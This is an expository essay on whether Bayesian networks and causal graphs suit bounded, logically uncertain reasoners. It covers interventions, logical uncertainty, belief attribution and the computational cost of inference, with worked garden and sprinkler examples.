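# Whether causal graphs are the right representation of the world for bounded and logically uncertain agents

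## Bayesian networks, causal graphs and bounded reasoners

A causal graph models part of the world as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to their effects. Do reasoners with limited computing power, including people and trained AI systems, hold beliefs in this form? And should an agent use a causal graph to decide what to do?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces causal modelling to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since adopted it, largely because they can use the same model to make predictions from observations and to predict the effects of interventions. Much of the theory concerns what someone could infer in principle, given exact probabilities, and sets aside the calculations required, which actual reasoners often cannot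 finish.

### From a joint distribution to a network

On a given day, it may or may not rain, a garden sprinkler may or may not run, and the garden path may or may not be wet. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables, here eight combinations. Every other probability involving these variables can be calculated from those eight. For example, the conditional probability of rain given that the sprinkler runs, written P(rain | sprinkler), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that the sprinkler runs.

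A Bayesian network builds the joint distribution out of smaller pieces. It consists of a directed acyclic graph (variables with arrows between them, where no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point) and a probability table for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point straight into it. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

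Suppose it rains on half of all days. The sprinkler has an imperfect rain sensor, so it runs on 10% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. Rain and the sprinkler together always wet the pavement. Rain alone wets it 90% of the time, and the sprinkler alone 60% of the time, because wind sometimes blows the spray away. Without either, the pavement stays dry. The graph has arrows from rain to the sprinkler and the pavement, and from the sprinkler to the pavement. The probability that it rains, the sprinkler runs and the pavement gets wet on a given day is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05.

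The product formula holds only if the distribution meets the Markov condition, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants (the variables that can't be reached from it by following the arrows) once its parents are known. For example, we could add a fourth variable to the garden, whether the pavement is slippery, with a single arrow into it from wetness. The condition then requires that, for someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet, learning about the rain or the sprinkler doesn't change how likely it is to be slippery. Any joint distribution equals P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) and so on, with the variables in any order. If we choose an order in which parents come before their children, the Markov condition lets us condition each variable on its parents alone, which gives the product formula.

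One can read independences off the graph by following a path and looking at the variable in the middle. In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are generally dependent but become independent once one knows B, as with rain, wetness and slipperiness. A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way, since two effects of a common cause are generally dependent until one knows the cause. At a collider, A → B ← C, A and C start out independent, and learning B generally makes them dependent. This happens in the garden example if a timer replaces the rain sensor and runs the sprinkler on a quarter of all days, whatever the weather. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise the probability of rain from 50% to 86%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, they should lower it to 62.5%, because the sprinkler partly explains the water.

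Longer paths follow the same rules at each step. A path is blocked, meaning it carries no information, if it contains a chain or fork variable whose value is known, or a collider for which neither its own value nor that of any descendant is known. Two variables are independent given what is known if every path between them is blocked. They can also be independent when a path is open. Rain wets the pavement directly but also switches off the sprinkler, and if the two effects cancelled exactly, rain and wetness would be independent despite the arrows connecting them. The assumption that no such coincidences occur is called faithfulness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a rule of method rather than a truth about causes.

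Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that a system meets the Markov condition if each variable is a fixed function of its parents and an error term, which stands for all the causes that the model omits, and if the error terms are independent of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases where the condition fails. Measurements on two entangled particles can be perfectly anticorrelated although neither affects the other and no local common cause explains the correlation. The condition can also fail when variables are too coarse, because knowing only that a common cause is "high" or "low" leaves some correlation between its effects. It can also fail when variables overlap in meaning. If X, Y and Z are independent quantities, then X + Y and Y + Z are correlated, yet neither sum causes the other. This correlation comes from arithmetic rather than a physical process, and such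 overlaps are common among mathematical statements.

### Observing the sprinkler and switching it on

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal. A causal graph is a Bayesian network whose arrows also show what would change if someone set a variable from outside, which is called an intervention. An intervention removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the product formula, it replaces the variable's table with one that gives the chosen value probability 1, and all the other tables stay the same. Pearl writes the resulting probability as P(wet | do(sprinkler on)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(wet | sprinkler on).

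Suppose the rain sensor is back in place and a passer-by sees the sprinkler running. Rain and a running sprinkler occur together on 5% of days and the sprinkler runs on 25% of days, so the probability of rain is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The pavement is wet with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If the gardener instead overrides the sensor and switches the sprinkler on herself, her action is no evidence about the weather. The probability of rain stays at 0.5, and the pavement is wet with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. The same method applies when the sprinkler is off.

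| Sprinkler | Rain, observing | Wet, observing | Rain, intervening | Wet, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Off | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Seeing the sprinkler on and switching it on give different answers because a sprinkler that starts by itself is a sign of a dry day, when nothing else wets the ground. Comparing days with and without the sprinkler on would suggest that it raises the chance of wet ground by 14 percentage points, but switching it on rather than off raises that chance by 35 points.

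### Graphs that imply the same independences

Passive observation cannot always distinguish one causal graph from another. Multiplying the tables of the chain A → B → C gives P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b), and multiplying those of the fork A ← B → C gives P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b). These products are equal because P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b) are both the probability of a and b together, so any distribution that fits one graph fits the other. Both graphs imply only that A and C are independent given B, and the same is true of the reversed chain, A ← B ← C. But the graphs make different predictions about action, since setting A from outside changes C in the chain but not in the fork.

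So data alone may not fix the arrows. How much they leave open depends on what else one is prepared to assume, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main results:

- Under faithfulness, and with no hidden common causes, the collider A → B ← C has a pattern of independences that no other graph on the same three variables shares.
- If one knows the order in which the variables occur, the distribution determines the graph, provided that there are no hidden common causes or superfluous arrows and that every combination of values has some probability.
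- For continuous variables with linear relations, independent noise that does not follow the bell curve is enough to give the arrows away. With discrete variables and no restriction on the functions between them, no such trick is available.
- Experiments always recover the full graph when no common causes are hidden, though one may have to intervene separately on all but one of the variables.

Two people could therefore assign the same probabilities to everything they might ever observe and still disagree about what would happen if they acted. A complete joint distribution does not determine a causal graph without some further assumption.

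### Uncertainty about what follows

A bounded reasoner has limited computation, so it does not know all the consequences of what it believes. Beliefs are coherent if their probabilities obey the axioms of probability, including for logically related sentences. For example, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. No bounded reasoner can be fully coherent except by luck. The value of a distant digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so a coherent reasoner must give the correct value probability 1, but a bounded reasoner may be unable to compute it.

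*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts with a reasoner who knows what program a computer is running but is unsure of its output. The reasoner may be unsure because the input depended on a coin toss they did not see, which they can resolve only by looking at the coin. Or they may know the input but not have calculated the output, which is some far-off digit of pi. This second case is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that logic or calculation settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out. Given enough time, thought alone can remove it.

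Some calculations would take more time than anyone will ever have. *Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) describes a record computation of pi that ran for nearly 110 days without a break and reached 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10^14. The digit at position 10^100 is far out of reach, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%.

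A coherent reasoner cannot assign a probability of 10% to "the digit is a 7". If the digit is a 7, the statement is a theorem of arithmetic, and any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the denial shows that the probability must be zero. This complaint dates back at least to 1967, when *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012) first appeared. The paper takes up a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

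A bounded reasoner's probabilities should still satisfy some constraints. For example, a reasoner who notices that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 should give the two outputs probabilities that add up to no more than 1, well before it has run the program. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for approximate coherence of this sort. Their logical inductor, a process that assigns changing probabilities to logical sentences so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit them without limit, becomes fully coherent only in the limit of infinite time.

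This is a problem for networks over mathematical facts. The tables of a Bayesian network always multiply out to a proper distribution over its variables, but that distribution can give positive probability to logically impossible combinations of values. If one variable stands for "the digit is a 7" and another for "the digit is odd", and the tables are filled in as if these were rain and wet pavement, the network may give some probability to an even 7. Anyone would spot that mistake, but a bounded reasoner may have no practical way to spot it when the variables are the outputs of two long programs that always agree for reasons nobody has noticed.

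### Choosing, and two questions about belief

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that the agent performs it. Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome when the act is treated as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as one between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which help produce it.

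The same act is usually best under both the evidential and the causal rule, but the two differ in an example from the entry on causal models. Cheryl has occasional potassium deficiencies that she cannot detect. They tend to cause her both to eat a banana and to get a migraine, so the graph is a fork. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. With the entry's numbers, the probability of a migraine is about 65% given that she eats a banana and about 12% given that she does not. Under the evidential rule, eating the banana is therefore worth about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. If she instead treats eating as an intervention, the arrow from potassium to banana disappears and the probability of a migraine is 26% either way. Eating the banana is then worth −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat it.

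The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she will no longer believe that potassium determines what she eats for breakfast, so her own graph will lack that arrow and the two rules will agree. How much the rules differ in practice therefore depends on what an agent believes causes its own choices.

Whether the beliefs of bounded reasoners are like a causal graph is a descriptive question, and whether they should be is a normative one. Experiments and theorems can bear on the descriptive question once "like" is defined. It could mean anything from the existence of some network that fits the probabilities to a match with the reasoner's internal computation. A gardener's beliefs might fit a causal graph perfectly and lead her to bad decisions because the sensor's arrow points the wrong way. Her neighbour might have no graph in mind and water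 on the right days out of habit.

Logical uncertainty makes the normative question harder, because getting as close to coherence as possible is not an adequate standard for a bounded reasoner. Suppose one person gives each possible value of that distant digit a probability of 10%, while another is almost sure, for no reason, that it is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues would rightly be suspicious of the second person's methods. Yet both people are incoherent, and if the digit happens to be a 9, the second person is closer to the coherent answer.

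## What it means for beliefs to behave as if the world were a network

Someone who claims that a gardener's beliefs are like a causal graph could mean any of four things. Here they are, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. Some Bayesian network fits her beliefs, which means that its tables multiply out to the probabilities she assigns.
2. A sparse network fits them, one that leaves many pairs of variables without an arrow between them.
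3. Her expectations about interventions follow the graph. When she predicts what would happen if someone switched on the sprinkler, she reaches the answer one gets by deleting the arrows into the sprinkler.
4. Her internal computation corresponds to the graph. Some state of her brain stands for each variable, and the steps by which she reaches an answer do the work of the arrows.

The top level of the ordering does not always imply the one below it, because a machine could calculate with a Bayesian network step by step without having any expectations about interventions.

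### Coherent beliefs always fit some network

Suppose the gardener assigns coherent probabilities to every combination of values of some variables. We can put the variables in any order and draw an arrow to each one from every variable before it. The graph is then fully connected, and its product formula is the chain rule, which holds for every joint distribution. The Markov condition cannot fail, because the only non-descendants of a variable are its parents. If some combination of the parents' values has probability zero, the corresponding row of the variable's probability table can contain any distribution.

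Any coherent beliefs about rain, the sprinkler and the pavement fit at least six networks, one for each ordering of the three variables. In some of these networks, an arrow runs from wet pavement to rain. So we can't infer anything about how the gardener thinks the world works just from the fact that some network fits the gardener's beliefs.

If a network can reproduce an agent's probabilities, they form a proper joint distribution. A bounded reasoner can fail to meet even this condition. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain has no joint distribution for a network to reproduce. But a network can still fit beliefs that contain logical mistakes, such as the belief that a digit of pi might be both 7 and even.

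### Sparse networks and the length of a description

A missing arrow implies an independence, so a sparse network can fail to fit an agent's beliefs. If every variable depends on every other no matter what else the agent knows, only a fully connected graph fits. But a sparse network that fits need not be causal.

In a second garden, it rains on a quarter of days, and a timer runs the sprinkler one day in seven, whatever the weather. The pavement is wet on 98% of days with both rain and the sprinkler, 90% of days with rain alone, 80% with the sprinkler alone and 1% with neither. A wet pavement is slippery 75% of the time and a dry one 1% of the time. The causal graph has arrows from rain and the sprinkler to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness.

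Suppose someone has only the sixteen probabilities that these numbers imply. A standard method for building a network takes the variables in some order and gives each one, as parents, the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. If the order is rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness, the method returns the causal graph. If the order is wetness, sprinkler, slipperiness, rain, the arrows run from wetness to the other three variables and from the sprinkler to rain. Arrows can only run from earlier variables to later ones, so rain could not have become a cause of wetness in the second order.

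The backward network has four of the six possible arrows and the causal graph has three, but every question about observations has the same answer in both. But if someone covers the pavement with a tarpaulin to keep it dry, the probability of rain stays at 25% in the causal graph and drops to about 3% in the backward network.

One argument that the data can still favour the causal graph is that it gives a shorter description. Its tables need eight numbers (one for rain, one for the sprinkler, four for wetness and two for slipperiness), while the backward network needs nine. Records of n days fix each number to an accuracy of about 1/√n, so writing one down takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 6.6 bits for 10,000 days. If each extra bit halves the weight we give a hypothesis, the backward network's extra number puts the causal graph ahead by about 100 to 1, even if nobody has intervened on the pavement.

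Leaving out an arrow that belongs in the graph lengthens the description of the records by some average amount per day, so the penalty grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for a superfluous number grows only with log n. So given enough data, the shortest description has the arrows that the dependences require and no extra ones.

This argument picks out the causal graph only if that graph is strictly shorter than its rivals, and often it isn't. The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C each need five numbers when the variables are yes-or-no. In the earlier garden, with the rain sensor, an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the graphs for all six orderings need seven numbers each, and longer records would never favour the right one. One of the six has an arrow from the sprinkler to rain. It gives a probability of 0.68 that the pavement will be wet if the sprinkler is switched on,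 but the right answer is 0.80.

The argument also fails when effects cancel. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by making the boiler burn more gas on cold days. The records then show that gas use depends on the weather and that room temperature depends on neither. The shortest network gives room temperature no arrows, although turning the boiler off would chill the room. Faithfulness, which rules out such cancellations, is a poor assumption for systems designed or evolved to hold something steady.

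Weak effects cause a milder version of the same problem. An agent can tell the chain A → B → C from the collider A → B ← C by checking whether A and C are correlated. If the relations are linear and each link in the chain has a correlation of 0.1, the correlation between A and C is only 0.01. It takes about 10,000 observations just to shrink the sampling noise to that size.

### What changes when somebody acts

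Days when something about the garden changes provide better evidence. When the tarpaulin is down, the causal graph needs only a new table for wetness, while the backward network needs several new tables because the frequency of rain on dry days rises from 3% to 25% and that of the sprinkler running rises from 3% to 14%. The causal graph can describe a varied collection of days as one set of tables with a few local changes. This can settle cases that ordinary records leave tied. For example, when the gardener overrides her rain sensor, only the sprinkler's table changes in the right graph.

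The test about interventions checks whether a reasoner's expectations have this form. This is demanding because four yes-or-no variables allow 80 different interventions, since each variable can be left alone, set to yes or set to no, and the reasoner's expectations about all of them must follow from the second garden's eight numbers. Theorems that recover a causal graph from an agent's preferences or performance rely on expectations of this sort. A reasoner can pass the test and still be wrong about the world. For example, someone who believes that wet pavements cause rain passes if she also expects that keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin will prevent rain.

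### A reasoner who is unsure which model is right

A reasoner may consider nothing but sparse graphs and still hold beliefs that no sparse graph fits. Suppose the gardener sows two seeds in cold soil without knowing whether the species germinates in the cold. On one model it does, and each seed sprouts with probability 0.9, independently of the other. On the other model each sprouts with probability 0.1, again independently. Write X for "the first seed sprouts" and Y for "the second seed sprouts". Neither model has an arrow between X and Y. If she gives each model a probability of 0.5, then:

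P(X) = P(Y) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(X and Y) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

If the two seeds were independent, the probability that both sprout would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she sees the first seed sprout, she should raise her probability for the second from 50% to 82%, since she has learned something about the species. With ten seeds, any two remain dependent however many of the others she has inspected, because she is never completely sure which model is right. Only a fully connected graph over the seeds fits her beliefs.

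She can repair this by adding a variable M for which model is right, with an arrow to each seed. The seeds are independent given M, so the graph is sparse again. The graph also handles interventions correctly. If she moves the first seed to a heated tray to make it sprout, she learns nothing about how the species copes with cold, so her probability that the second seed sprouts should stay at 50%. A graph with an arrow from X to Y in place of M would wrongly raise it to 82%.

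The repair has costs:

- For two seeds, M makes the network larger, with five numbers instead of three. (With ten seeds it saves a great deal, 21 numbers against 1,023.)
- Nobody can set M from outside, since nobody can decree that a species germinates in the cold. The arrows out of M therefore describe what the gardener would learn, and it is unclear what they predict about any action.
- News about one seed now has to pass through M to every other seed. A reasoner with a thousand candidate models needs a thousand values of M and a set of probabilities for each.
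- If one model has X → Y and the other has Y → X, no acyclic graph contains both arrows. She can keep a separate graph for each value of M, but then she has a collection of networks and no single one.

This can easily happen to a bounded reasoner, because the models may differ in the result they give for a calculation she hasn't finished. M then stands for a mathematical fact.

### Finding a network inside a computation

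One could say that people reason as if they used a network if their answers match the network's, however they reach them. A memorised list of answers would meet that standard. To claim that the internal computation corresponds to a graph, one has to say when a computation contains a network that nobody deliberately built into it.

A seismologist with no training in statistics might use scores to combine the readings from a set of unreliable earthquake sensors. She gives each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, based on her feeling for how reliable it is. She then adds up the scores that match what the sensors did, and takes a high total to mean that there is probably an earthquake.

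Without knowing it, she is using a naive Bayes model. This is a network with one hidden variable, here whether there is an earthquake, and an arrow from it to each observation. The observations have no arrows among themselves. Bayes' rule is simple in this network if we use odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log odds of an earthquake = log prior odds + the sum over sensors of log [P(reading | earthquake) / P(reading | no earthquake)]

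Each term in the sum depends on one sensor, so it can serve as that sensor's score. For example, if a sensor goes off in 90% of earthquakes and 10% of quiet periods, its score is ln 9 (about 2.2) when it goes off and −2.2 when it doesn't. The seismologist implicitly uses this model even if it is false, as it would be if the sensors shared a power supply and tended to fail together.

The same idea applies to any system that computes something from its inputs, such as a living cell or a trained neural network. Let f(x) be a quantity that the system computes from the inputs x1, ..., xn. It could be the system's final output or some intermediate result. The system contains a naive Bayes model of a yes-or-no hidden variable if there are functions G and g1, ..., gn and a constant c such that, for every input,

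G(f(x)) = c + g1(x1) + ... + gn(xn)

Here G translates the system's quantity into log odds, c is the log prior odds, and each g is the evidence from one input.

If G always increases with f, some functions have no solution. Let f = x1^(x2^x3), with x1 = 2. When x2 is 2, raising x3 from 1 to 2 increases f from 4 to 16. When x2 is ½, the same change reduces f from about 1.41 to 1.19. The right-hand side of the equation would therefore have to increase in the first case and decrease in the second, which is impossible because a change in x3 adds the same amount to it whatever x2 is.

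Without the condition on G, every function has a solution in which G and all the g's are constant. The system then counts as having a belief about earthquakes that never changes, whatever its sensors detect. For some systems this is the only solution. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two sensors goes off. The two sensors' contributions must cancel, because the alarm is silent both when neither goes off and when both do. They must also be equal, because the alarm sounds when either goes off alone. Both contributions must therefore be zero.

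Requiring G to be strictly increasing excludes the constant solution. But it also excludes systems whose f holds something besides the belief, such as the number of readings so far, and these systems might well be reasoning about earthquakes. Mathematicians who study these kinds of equations usually assume an increasing G for convenience. It is not obvious what condition would be better motivated.

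Even a non-trivial solution may not be unique. If the prior odds of an earthquake are 1 to 99, and the sensor goes off in 90% of earthquakes and 10% of quiet periods, the odds become 1 to 11 when it goes off and 1 to 891 when it doesn't. Prior odds of 1 to 33, with a sensor that goes off in 97.5% of earthquakes and 32.5% of quiet periods, give the same two results, so we can't tell from the seismologist's arithmetic which combination of prior odds and sensor reliability she believes.

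### Beliefs that update correctly

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, add a requirement of consistency over time. They consider a machine with a set of states and a rule for how inputs change its state. An interpretation consists of a model of how some hidden variable produces inputs and, for each state, a probability distribution over that variable. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives.

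One of their examples is a machine that keeps a running total k, adding 1 for one kind of input and subtracting 1 for the other. If the inputs are heads and tails, we can interpret the machine as deciding between a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Its probability for the first coin is 1 / (1 + 3^(−k)). At k = 1 this is 75%, and another head raises it to 90%, as Bayes' rule requires, because each head triples the odds. The log odds are k × ln 3, so this is the same kind of sum as the seismologist's.

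But we could equally interpret the machine as deciding whether a coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds by nine, and k = 2 means a probability of about 99%. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's dynamics alone cannot determine the correct interpretation, though its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might. An interpretation also need not match the world. It can attribute to the machine a belief that its inputs are independent tosses of one coin, even if they depend on each other in complicated ways.

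Consistency does exclude some machines. If a machine has finitely many states and any input could take it from any state to any other, however rarely, all its states must carry the same belief. Bayes' rule allows only one new distribution for a given belief and input, and any state might come next. So if a machine tracked the evidence almost perfectly but had a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into a random state, its beliefs could never change. That seems too strict for brains or any real hardware. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar requirements could be written for approximate Bayesian updating, which would suit bounded reasoners better.

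If a state assigns probability zero to an input, the requirement places no constraint on what the machine does when that input arrives, because Bayes' rule doesn't define an update in that case.

According to *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), Bayes' rule rules out very little if an observer may choose the model freely. The observer can present an updating rule as Bayesian whenever the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with every weight positive. Suppose the gardener first gives rain a 50% chance, then moves to 90% after one forecast or 20% after the other. Since 0.5 = 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2, the observer can present her as Bayesian by supposing that she expected the first forecast with probability 3/7. This would be impossible if both forecasts raised her probability of rain.

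### Reading beliefs off behaviour

An observer who sees only what a system does has even more freedom in choosing which beliefs to attribute to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask when a system acts as if it had a certain goal and certain beliefs about its environment. They find that for every deterministic behaviour, there is a goal and an environment that make it the only optimal behaviour. The observer can always suppose the system believes that behaving any other way would make success impossible. They admit that such an explanation is unlikely to be very useful.

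In this framework, a system that acts optimally for one set of beliefs will also act optimally for an updated set. Oddly, the update must condition on the system not having reached its goal yet, as well as on what it has sensed. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once, and its first step has a 90% chance of success. If the step succeeds, the agent ends up in place X, and otherwise in place Y, but it cannot tell the two apart. It should then act as if it were certainly in Y, since it has nothing left to gain in X. An observer might conclude that the agent was certain it was in Y, when the probability of that was 10%.

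Even this kind of updating can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a motorist wants the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. He leaves too early if he always exits and misses his turning if he never does. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time. This is his best policy, but no way of attributing beliefs to him makes them update as required.

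Success at a task doesn't guarantee an interesting model either. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their theorem covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, including robots with no apparent model inside. It calls an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment stay within a desired range forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as holding and updating beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, but the model may be trivial. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects Bayesian beliefs to a related principle in control theory, though its result requires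 the controller to observe everything about the system it controls.

Looking inside the system helps only if one limits how the observer may translate its states. To test whether a neural network implements a given algorithm, researchers sometimes match parts of its internal activity to the algorithm's variables, then change that activity and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any deep neural network if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, the matches were nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and the translations also worked on new data. Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but is justified only with reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise,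 one has to trade the accuracy of the match against the complexity of the translation.

Bounded reasoners pose a further difficulty. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues point out that their framework cannot separate these beliefs, since both describe the same state of the world. They suspect that separating them would require considerably more formal machinery and would involve considering how a system processes information, including its delays and errors.

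## What a graph saves a bounded reasoner, and what it still costs

A bounded reasoner cannot store a probability for every combination of values its variables can take. For twenty yes-or-no variables, the full joint distribution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers (the last probability follows from the others because they all add up to 1). In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. If no variable has more than three parents, twenty variables need at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers. For forty variables with the same limit on parents, the full distribution takes about a trillion numbers and the network at most 320.

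Limited memory is therefore a good reason to use a sparse network. But it is a reason to use any compact description, and some of these are not sparse graphs. Suppose twenty lamps come on at random, except that the wiring always keeps the number of lit lamps even. Whatever order we put the lamps in, the last one depends on all nineteen others, so a network over the lamps alone needs a table with 524,288 rows. Yet the rule fits in one short sentence. A reasoner can make the graph sparse by adding variables for whether the number of lamps lit so far is even, but it first has to think of adding those variables.

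Beliefs can also be stored compactly as a short list of possibilities. Suppose the gardener has fifty opinions about twenty yes-or-no variables, each giving a probability to some event, such as 30% to "rain or frost". If her opinions are coherent, some joint distribution agrees with all fifty and gives positive probability to at most 51 of the million or so combinations. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) explains that results of this kind follow from linear algebra. But this distribution gives every other combination probability zero, so it would be useless the first time one of them occurred. A sparse graph gives reasonable probabilities to combinations she has never considered, if the independences it assumes roughly hold.

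### Why a small network can be hard to use

Someone who has stored 160 numbers may not know what they imply. To find the probability that one variable is "yes", the obvious method is to multiply the table entries for each combination of the other variables' values, then add up the products. With twenty variables, that means 524,288 combinations, which a laptop can handle easily. A network of a hundred variables with up to three parents each holds at most 800 numbers, but the sum has 2^99 terms, which would take about 20,000 years to add at a billion billion terms per second.

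Cleverer methods exist, but probably none is fast on every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

One of these puzzles is satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether we can make each letter in a formula such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) true or false so that the whole formula is true. We can encode the puzzle as a network. Each letter becomes a variable with no parents that is true with probability 0.5. Each bracket becomes a variable whose parents are its three letters, and a chain of further variables records whether all the brackets so far are true. No variable has more than three parents, so the tables are small. If the formula has n letters and s solutions, the last variable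 in the chain is true with probability s / 2^n. Telling whether this probability is above zero therefore solves the puzzle. Calculating it exactly also gives the number of solutions, which seems to be harder.

A rough answer is sometimes much easier to get than an exact one. The gardener could simulate 10,000 days by drawing each variable in turn from its table, then count how often the pavement is wet. Her estimate would usually be within one percentage point, however many variables there were. But if she wants the chance of rain given an event that happens on one day in a million, she would need about ten billion simulated days to get 10,000 on which the event occurs. Some theories of human error suppose that people sample in a similar way but draw far too few samples.

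Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from the French national research organisation CNRS, lists their result alongside Cooper's and concludes that the only option is to simplify the problem.

Approximation doesn't help, because a method that always gave conditional probabilities with an error of less than 0.5 could be used to solve the puzzle. That guarantee is very weak, since always answering 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. We first ask the method how probable it is that a is true, given that the formula is true. If the answer is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes a true, and we set a to true. If the answer is below 0.5, the real probability is below one, so some solution makes a false, and we set a to false. We then add a's value to what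 is given and ask about b. After n questions every letter has a value, and these values solve the puzzle if it has a solution.

Finding the most probable combination of values is also NP-hard. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that this holds even when the size of the stored network grows only linearly with the number of variables.

All these results concern the worst case, which a reasoner may rarely meet. For example, when people pursue many goals at once, finding the combination of goals that best explains someone's actions is hard in general, but it becomes tractable when one combination has a high probability.

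### Treewidth

Suppose a hundred people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each has a 99% chance of repeating what they heard. The causal graph is a chain. If someone says "yes" with probability p, the next person does so with probability 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). If the first person says "yes", applying this formula 99 times gives a probability of about 57% that the last person does too. The calculation is quick because each step needs only the result for the previous person.

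Treewidth measures how well this trick works on other graphs. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) defines it using a procedure that first joins every pair of variables that share a child and ignores the direction of the arrows. The procedure then removes the variables one at a time, each time joining all the remaining neighbours of the removed variable to one another. The removed variable and those neighbours form a cluster, and the calculation needs a table covering every combination of the cluster's values. The width of a removal order is the size of its largest cluster minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves.

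The chain has treewidth 1. In the garden with the timer, rain and the sprinkler each have an arrow into wetness, and wetness has an arrow into slipperiness. If we remove slipperiness first and then rain, the largest cluster is rain, sprinkler and wetness, so the width is 2, the smallest possible. Removing wetness first would put all four variables in one cluster.

Inference takes time of order n × exp(w), where n is the number of variables and w is the width of the order in which they are removed. If the width stays the same, doubling the number of variables only roughly doubles the work. But with yes-or-no variables, each extra unit of width doubles the size of the largest table.

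A network can have a large treewidth even when each variable has few parents. In a field of 100 × 100 plots, for example, whether each plot has pests might depend on the plots to its north and west. No variable then has more than two parents, and the tables hold fewer than 40,000 numbers in total. But the treewidth is 100, so even the best removal order needs a table with 2^101 entries, more than 10^30. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that random networks also stop having bounded treewidth while they are still sparse.

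A reasoner could consider only networks of small treewidth, but it would then have to leave out some real dependences, such as many of those between neighbouring plots. Choosing which to leave out is also difficult. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) notes that finding a network's treewidth and learning a network under a limit on treewidth are both NP-hard.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

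If a reasoner has a causal graph with all its probability tables, predicting the effect of an intervention takes no more work than predicting from an observation. The intervention removes arrows and replaces a table, so it cannot increase the treewidth.

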